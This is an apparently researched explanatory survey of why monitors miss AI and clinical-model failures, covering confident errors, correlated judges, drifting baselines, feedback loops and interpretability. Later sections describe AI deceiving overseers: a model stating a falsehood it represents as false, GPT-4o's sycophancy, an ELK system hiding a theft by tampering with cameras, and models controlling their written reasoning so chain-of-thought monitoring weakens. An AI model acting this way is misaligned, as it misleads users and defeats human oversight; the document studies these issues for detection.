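Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. All had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. The researchers also tested three model families without the chat format. In these tests, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format explains only part of the increase.

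They then drew ten new samples for each of 1,000 confident errors by two tuned models. The table shows how often the errors persisted.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 68% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 50% |

The exact values are somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues describe them in one place as a share of errors and in another as a share of sampled answers, and their counts of confident errors differ between tables.

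Raising the temperature makes errors vary more but barely helps a monitor. For Mistral-7B, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the AUROC of agreement between samples only from 0.535 to 0.548, presumably because right answers vary more too. At 1.0, only 12% of samples contained the right answer.

In the Mistral results, the tuned model gave 5,499 confident answers, of which 1,366 (25%) were wrong. If 68% of those errors and 95% of the right answers repeat, agreement lowers the chance of error from 25% to 19%. The real gain is probably smaller, since a test with those two rates would have an AUROC of 0.63. But confident errors were only about a tenth of the model's errors, and a monitor can catch many of the others. The 70% row in the earlier table therefore describes confident errors better than errors in general.

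On much harder questions, the same errors can recur often even without such a selection. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers, drawn 50 at a time, to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. In one comparison on the science questions, the samples largely agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

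### Stable but wrong

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, considers the possibility that a model can be stable and wrong. This is an alternative to the explanation that confident errors are fragile and a small disturbance would expose them. He illustrates stable error with a simple system that returns to a fixed point after a disturbance. Suppose a state follows the rule z → 0.5z + 1. It approaches 2 from any starting value, and each step halves the effect of a disturbance. If the correct value is 3, the system still settles at 2, and disturbing it does not reveal the error.

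Okutomi looked for fragility by adding small random noise to the inputs of three open-weight models and measuring how far their internal states moved. He compared 40 yes/no questions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered correctly with 40 that it had confidently answered wrongly. The differences were small, and all their 95% intervals included zero. This is weak evidence for stable errors, because he sorted the questions by whether GPT-4.1 mini had answered them correctly, rather than whether the models he disturbed had.

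Okutomi tested self-assessment more directly. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer all 532 yes/no questions, it got 64% right. When he told it to check its reasoning and allowed it to abstain, it answered 57% of the questions and got 67% of those right. Confident errors fell from 21% of all questions to 6%, but mostly because the model answered less often or with less confidence, not because it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

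### Persistence across phrasings

Rephrasing a question changes a model's answers more than resampling does. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and temperatures. They counted an error as persistent if no version produced either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. They found that 36% of errors were persistent, and that at least one version produced the right answer for another 62%.

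Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of those that some version corrected. This seems to conflict with the results of Tan and colleagues because the definitions differ. A model that wrongly dates an event to 1912, then 1915, then 1921 makes a persistent error, even though its answers disagree with each other.

The result changed when one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know". The models then admitted uncertainty on most of the questions where their errors had persisted. Only 4% of errors remained persistent, and the detectors missed half of these, although the share missed varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model would admit uncertainty. A monitor can therefore score well in a test mainly by finding errors that the model would have admitted if asked.

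### Which monitor misses which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies errors into four types by whether the wrong answer repeats and whether its tokens have high probability.

| | Wrong answer varies | Wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: sampling or a judge can detect it | Entrenched: only a judge can detect it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: any of the three can detect it | Knotted: token probability or a judge can detect it |

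The terms are not standard. Kim, Gal and colleagues use "confabulation" for persistent errors, which is nearly the opposite.

The taxonomy implies that an operator who adds token probability to repeated sampling gains most on knotted errors and nothing on entrenched ones. Chauhan tested it on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. On TriviaQA, the best sampling method reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for the two larger models, which made far fewer errors. The best judges reached 0.84 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 and 0.63 for the larger models. These figures are slightly too high because Chauhan chose the best method in each group after seeing the results.

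Chauhan's results disagree with those of Huang and colleagues, who report an AUROC of 0.78 for semantic entropy on base models and only 0.51 on tuned ones. Chauhan found that a score based on semantic entropy reached 0.79 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Selection may explain much of the difference, because Huang and colleagues concentrated on answers with at least 95% token probability, where entrenched errors are common, while Chauhan included every answer.

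### What a second model adds

Only a judge that does not make the same mistake has a chance of catching a model's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found encouraging results. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this in a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property, here an error, from a model's hidden states. Probes can also look for deliberate falsehoods, but this one looks for any wrong answer. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states produces a score s_V. A probe on the first model produces s_M, and the monitor combines them:

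score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V.

λ is the weight that works best on separate validation data. Adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

Much of the gain seems to come from using a better model rather than a different one. For errors by Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, while a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing. Combining probes helped with two small second models, whose probes scored about 0.81 alone and brought the combined score to between 0.836 and 0.845.

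Two other papers find that disagreement between models can signal errors without a trained probe. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. In 12 of 15 pairs of models, this measure detected errors on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, better than the first model's own uncertainty. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines the 5% of answers for which a model's own samples showed the least uncertainty. Even among these answers, disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

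### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of truth when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. This agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

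The figures of 60% and 9.6% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose one model makes 100 errors and a second model is wrong on 16 of the same questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those 16 cases, the two share 9.6 of the 100 errors. The questions also differed. Tan and colleagues used open answers and counted an error as shared only when the second model repeated it.

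Shared errors bias judges in a predictable direction. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

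Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate accuracy from diversity. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false ones. If the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

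In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator choosing a judge should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how much shared error a monitor can prove without labels. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are as consistent as if they had accepted only the true one. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change what the monitor observes, so no analysis of the verdicts alone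 can distinguish these two cases.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions were enough to prove only that 2% to 11% were false. Half of the claims in these tests were false, so the rates would be lower for an assistant that is usually right.

Adding more judges runs into the same correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models had an average correlation between errors of 0.391. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

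n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which gives 2.2 votes for k = 9. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Multiple-choice tests can make this problem look smaller than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the same science questions required a free answer, there were some that no model answered correctly. With 67 models and only four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck, but lucky guesses are rare in open answers. When every model is wrong, neither voting nor selecting one model's answer can produce the right one.

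Several of these studies used old models, but newer models also share errors. In an exploratory check that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Ding found that confident errors recurred across models from different companies more often than expected by chance.

### Questions that no model can answer

A judge may also fail because neither it nor the model it judges has the information. Chauhan asked his three models 500 questions that have no known answer. He counted a response as correct if it contained one of a list of phrases such as "I don't know". Between 88% and 93% of the responses contained none of these phrases, and he classed them as confident fabrications.

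For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 monitors scored below 0.5. Self-assessment scored 0.33, so the model tended to rate its fabrications above its admissions of uncertainty. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 0.53. Chauhan argues that the judges fail because they have the same knowledge gap as the model they judge.

The scoring may also explain part of the failure. A judge that rates factual accuracy may not score "I don't know" above a plausible answer, and a response that admits uncertainty in words not on the scoring list counts as a fabrication. It is also unclear how often the fabrications repeated, because the sampling method Chauhan used to classify the answers gave every response from GPT-4o and Gemini the same value. Chauhan proposes recognising such questions before the model answers, then refusing them or looking for outside information.

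A second model would probably not have the correct answer to the benefits office's question either. If it reads the same outdated page, it is likely to confirm the limit of $2,000. If it answers from its training, it has no information about a change that took effect two days earlier, and it would also cause a false alarm once the office refreshed the index, just as a comparison with June's answers would.

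## When the baseline itself is wrong

A baseline shows what was usual during some period, even if it was wrong. The benefits office's June answers were correct in June. If the office had instead launched its assistant in August, with the outdated page already in the index, its first baseline would have contained the $2,000 limit, and every later answer with that limit would have matched it.

Four separate problems can make a baseline misleading:

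- Initial error: the system was already wrong when the operator recorded the baseline.
- Moving baseline: the operator updates the baseline so often that a slow decline becomes part of it.
- Mismatched metric: the number that the operator tracks stays level because it measures something other than the quality of the output.
- Feedback: the system's outputs change the outcomes that the operator uses to judge it.

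Correct labels and a fixed requirement, such as "at least 90% of answers must be right", would expose an initial error, a slow decline or a mismatched metric. But even correct labels can be misleading when the system's outputs affect the data used to monitor it.

### An error present from the first day

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

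| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model had a detection rate of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17%, and an AUROC of only 0.63. Of the 843 patients it detected, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so clinicians were already treating most of the others.

Suppose a hospital had switched the model on in January and used that month as its baseline. In both January and February, the model would have issued alerts for about 18% of stays and missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A monitor that compared February only with January would have raised no alarm, even if it had the correct diagnosis for every patient. The hospital would have needed a standard that did not come from the model's own record, such as a detection rate of at least 60%.

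Epic's figures were higher because it defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and did not count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had acted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance when restricted to data from before patients with sepsis had received any tests or treatment.

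This validation appeared about three years after the model's release, and other hospitals had the same problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combines three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and reports an AUROC of 0.65. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

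### A baseline that moves

Suppose the benefits office labels enough answers to know its assistant's accuracy exactly. Accuracy is 92% in January and falls by half a percentage point every month. The office raises an alarm when accuracy is more than two points below the reference. A rolling reference is the previous month's accuracy, while a fixed one is January's.

| Month | Accuracy | Drop from previous month | Drop from January |
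|---|---|---|---|
| February | 91.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| May | 90.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| June | 89.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| December | 86.5% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| December of the next year | 80.5% | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The office gets an alarm in June with the fixed reference but never gets one with the rolling reference, even though wrong answers rise from 800 to 1,950 a day.

If accuracy falls by r points a month and the reference is L months old, the monitor measures a drop of r × L points. At half a point a month, the reference must be more than four months old before the drop exceeds two points. A reference that averages the previous k months has an average age of (k + 1)/2 months, so it must cover at least eight months for the drop to exceed two points.

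Chance variation triggers some alarms, which makes any alarm hard to interpret. If the office labels 1,000 answers a month and accuracy stays at 92%, chance produces a drop of more than two points in about 5% of months. A real loss of half a point raises that share only to about 11%. The declining assistant would probably trigger an alarm within a year, but that alarm would look the same as a false alarm from a stable assistant.

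Operators have good reason to update a baseline, because an old one can raise alarms over corrections, as the June answers would have done once the office refreshed its index. But a rolling baseline can hide a gradual decline, so operators can keep a fixed one alongside it. Software teams have the same problem when they compare each release only with the previous one. If five releases in a row each lower a test score by 3%, the score falls 14% in total, but no single comparison shows a drop of more than 3%.

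Published incident reports rarely describe the period used to set the baseline, so clear real examples are hard to find. One fault at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, affected about 0.8% of requests to one model for more than three weeks in August 2025 before it spread. A monitor that compared complaints with a rolling baseline could have counted the early ones as normal, although Anthropic does not report using such a monitor.

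### A metric that stays level

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces that fault to the system that distributes requests between servers. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share rose after a routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August, and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

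Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. This second fault came from an older bug that a workaround had hidden from December 2024 until Anthropic removed the workaround. The earlier good behaviour had therefore depended on a workaround whose full effect the engineers did not know.

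Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and small trial groups. These checks missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final result may miss the mistake. Anthropic also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where the routing fault occurred.

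Averaging also dilutes such a fault. If accuracy on misrouted requests dropped by 20 points, average accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour, when 16% were. But follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so a few users could get worse answers throughout a conversation while the average barely moved.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, but its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could examine. It deployed the main routing fix on 4 September. On 12 September, Anthropic said in its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

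A metric can also improve because of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that tests on prepared questions had generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and no release test measured sycophancy.

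User approval is a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose users approve of 70% of an honest model's answers and 75% of a sycophantic model's. A monitor that raises an alarm when approval falls would record the sycophantic model as an improvement. OpenAI had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which it thinks probably amplified sycophancy.

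OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. The testers had been uneasy before the release, which conflicted with other evidence, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that made the tool worse:

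- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Its tests had correctly shown a slight loss of quality, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it.
- A bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.
- A new instruction limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing found no loss, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop.

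At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers experienced. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic says users' detailed reports enabled it to find and fix the faults.

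| Fault | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens (Anthropic) | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Sycophancy (OpenAI) | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Less reasoning (Anthropic) | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Discarded reasoning (Anthropic) | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Shorter answers (Anthropic) | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

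User feedback helped expose these incidents, but they don't show that users notice most faults. The companies could only explain faults that someone had noticed. All of these faults also made the tools visibly worse or stranger, whereas a user who gets a plausible wrong answer about an income limit sees little to report.

### A prediction that makes itself true

When a prediction influences what happens next, correct labels can make a harmful system look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has severe side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours have a lower chance of surviving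 six months, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing tumours and has no effect on the others.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
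|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Correct predictions | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A prediction counts as correct here if a patient with a slow-growing tumour survives or a patient with a fast-growing tumour dies. Twenty more patients die, and the model's accuracy rises by ten percentage points.

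The AUROC rises for the same reason. With only two groups, it is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. These shares rise from 70/120 and 50/80 before the change to 70/100 each afterwards.

The labels are all correct, but they only show what happened to patients with fast-growing tumours who weren't treated. The hospital needs to know how those patients would have fared if treated. The labels don't show that treatment would have saved 20 of the 70 who died.

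Calibration does change, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A loss of calibration could therefore alert the hospital. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new data, the model will predict 30% survival, which will be accurate as long as the hospital withholds treatment.

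*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of such a cycle. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital denies them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the new data cannot show that it would now help these patients, because none of them received it.

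Feedback can also make a beneficial model look worse. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into two groups of 100, one at high risk of a heart attack and one at low risk. Without treatment, 40 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a preventive drug, and only 20 people in that group have one. Total heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60. An alarm triggered by falling AUROC would flag this model but miss the one that harmed cancer patients.

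Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in eight situations.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
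| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only if there are two groups of patients, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. Simulations with plausible treatment effects produced harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, but simulations cannot measure how often this happens in hospitals.

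In the radiotherapy example, tracking survival itself would show a fall from 60% to 50%. In a real hospital, other treatments and the mix of patients may change at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can use the model.

### Alerts that change the labels

Successful treatment can also hide correct alerts. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of these cases. In the records, 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so only 20% of the alerts look correct, although 50% were.

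Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose adding the prevented cases back:

true share = observed share − (effect of the model / share of patients with alerts).

The model's effect is the change it causes in the overall deterioration rate, here −30/1,000, or −0.03. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50. In simulations where the model's true performance stayed constant but treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the observed share of correct alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms. The correction brought it close to the true value.

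To use it, the hospital has to estimate how many cases the treatment prevented. This requires assuming that its records include everything that influenced both who got treatment and who deteriorated. If doctors treated some patients because they looked ill in a way nobody wrote down, the estimate could be wrong, and the hospital could not tell from its data.

Alerts can bias the labels in the model's favour too. When Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. They counted a patient as having sepsis if organs began to fail around the time clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt clinicians to do both. A patient whose organs are failing for another reason can then be labelled as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. A patient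 with sepsis whom nobody treats never gets the label, so if the model fails to flag that patient, the evaluation doesn't count a miss.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which suggests that it did not greatly change how often patients received the label. However, all four health systems had previously used alerts from the original model. If those alerts had already changed clinicians' orders, the historical rate would include that effect, and comparing against it could not show the alerts' full influence.

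### What validation before release secures

Careful validation can prevent many of these problems. Testing Epic's original model against an independent definition of sepsis would have exposed its initial error before hospitals relied on it. But a validation result applies only to the patients, measure and period tested.

The same model can perform differently depending on the patients. At the four health systems, the AUROC of Epic's original model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a test at the best site would have supported the company's own figures. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The second version detected 60% of cases with an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.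 Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

The choice of measure can matter as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates the second version in two ways. Scoring each hospital stay once gives an AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts correct. Scoring every prediction separately gives an AUROC of 0.62, with about 4% correct. A validation that reports only the per-stay results gives little indication of how many false alerts a nurse will have to handle.

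Excluding patients also affects the measured detection rate. The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model misses all of them, a detection rate of 60% among the rest is 42% overall.

Validation also becomes outdated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually implicit, because patients, treatments and measurements change. For a language model, the servers and instructions can also change. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4 before its release could not have covered the traffic change of 29 August 2025.

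Feedback is harder to rule out in advance, because validation before release uses patients whose treatment the model has not yet influenced. In the radiotherapy example, a perfect validation would have confirmed that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survive. It would not have shown what would happen when the hospital withheld radiotherapy, because every patient in the data had received it.

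## Evidence from inside the model

A language model can write a false answer while its internal states contain the information that the answer is false. A monitor that reads those states might catch a misleading output that looks normal in every other record. By contrast, when Epic's original sepsis model gave a low score to a patient who had sepsis, that score was its best estimate, and nothing inside the model contradicted it.

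### Honest errors and represented falsehoods

Suppose two assistants each tell the woman with a monthly income of $2,100 that she earns too much to apply. One has learned only the old limit of $2,000. The other has learned the new limit of $2,200, but its training also rewarded it for discouraging applications. Both write the same sentence and would repeat it in every new sample. The first answer is an honest error because the model represents it as true, while the second is a represented falsehood because the model represents it as false.

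"Believes" is shorthand for "represents as true" and need not imply consciousness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) says that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it has the belief helps to predict its behaviour. For example, if the second assistant believes that the limit is $2,200, it might use that figure when it calculates next year's budget.

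| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes it | Correct answer | Honest error |
| Model disbelieves it | Accidental truth | Represented falsehood |

A perfect detector of statements the model disbelieves would flag everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. It would miss the first assistant's honest error. It would also flag a correct answer if that assistant told the woman she could apply while internally representing the limit as $2,000.

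A true statement can be deceptive under either of two definitions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that does not require intent. Roughly, an output is deceptive if it gives the user a belief that conflicts with the system's own and leads the user to act in a way that benefits the system. For example, "The limit was $2,000 in June" is true in July but could still discourage the woman from applying, and a detector that looks for statements the model represents as false would not flag it.

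### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the output looks right and only the inside of the system reveals the problem. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage people rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place.

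A person watching the footage could not tell that the diamond was gone. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted footage of a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal states. People provide the training answers, but only for cases simple enough for them to be sure.

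This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents as happening, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

| Case | Observer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | In place | In place | In place |
| Theft visible on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Clumsy tampering that people notice | Gone | Gone | Gone |
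| Theft hidden by tampering | In place | Gone | In place |

The training data contain only the first three kinds of case, on which the reporters agree. To see why more data of this kind cannot help, let dᵢ be the true location of the diamond in case i, vᵢ the footage, and h(vᵢ) what an observer would believe. The training label is h(vᵢ). If a reporter loses one point for each answer that differs from the label, then

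loss of the direct translator = number of cases where dᵢ ≠ h(vᵢ),

loss of the human simulator = number of cases where h(vᵢ) ≠ h(vᵢ) = 0.

The human simulator's training loss is never higher than the direct translator's. If the observers are always right, both reporters have a loss of zero. If 10 of 1,000 training cases contain hidden tampering that the observers missed, the direct translator has a loss of ten because it answers those cases correctly. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT users' ratings in training had a similar weakness, since a rating records what a user thinks of an answer.

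The argument proves that the labels do not favour the direct translator, but it does not prove that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which would result. The direct translator might be easier to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject this one because it could produce a human simulator.

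More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a system that searches for actions that produce good-looking footage may also find ways around the new cameras.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers entries to a contest on this problem, describes another idea. The idea uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other it has been stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter that always gave the wrong answer would also answer differently in the two worlds, so a difference alone does not establish which answer is true.

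### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the second assistant writes "The limit is now $2,200, but I should discourage this application", a monitor that reads its reasoning can identify the represented falsehood. This works only if two premises hold:

1. The written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.
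2. The part of the computation that matters, here the conflict between the answer and the limit the model has learned, appears in the text.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less effective.

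Later evidence supports that warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, similarly find that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

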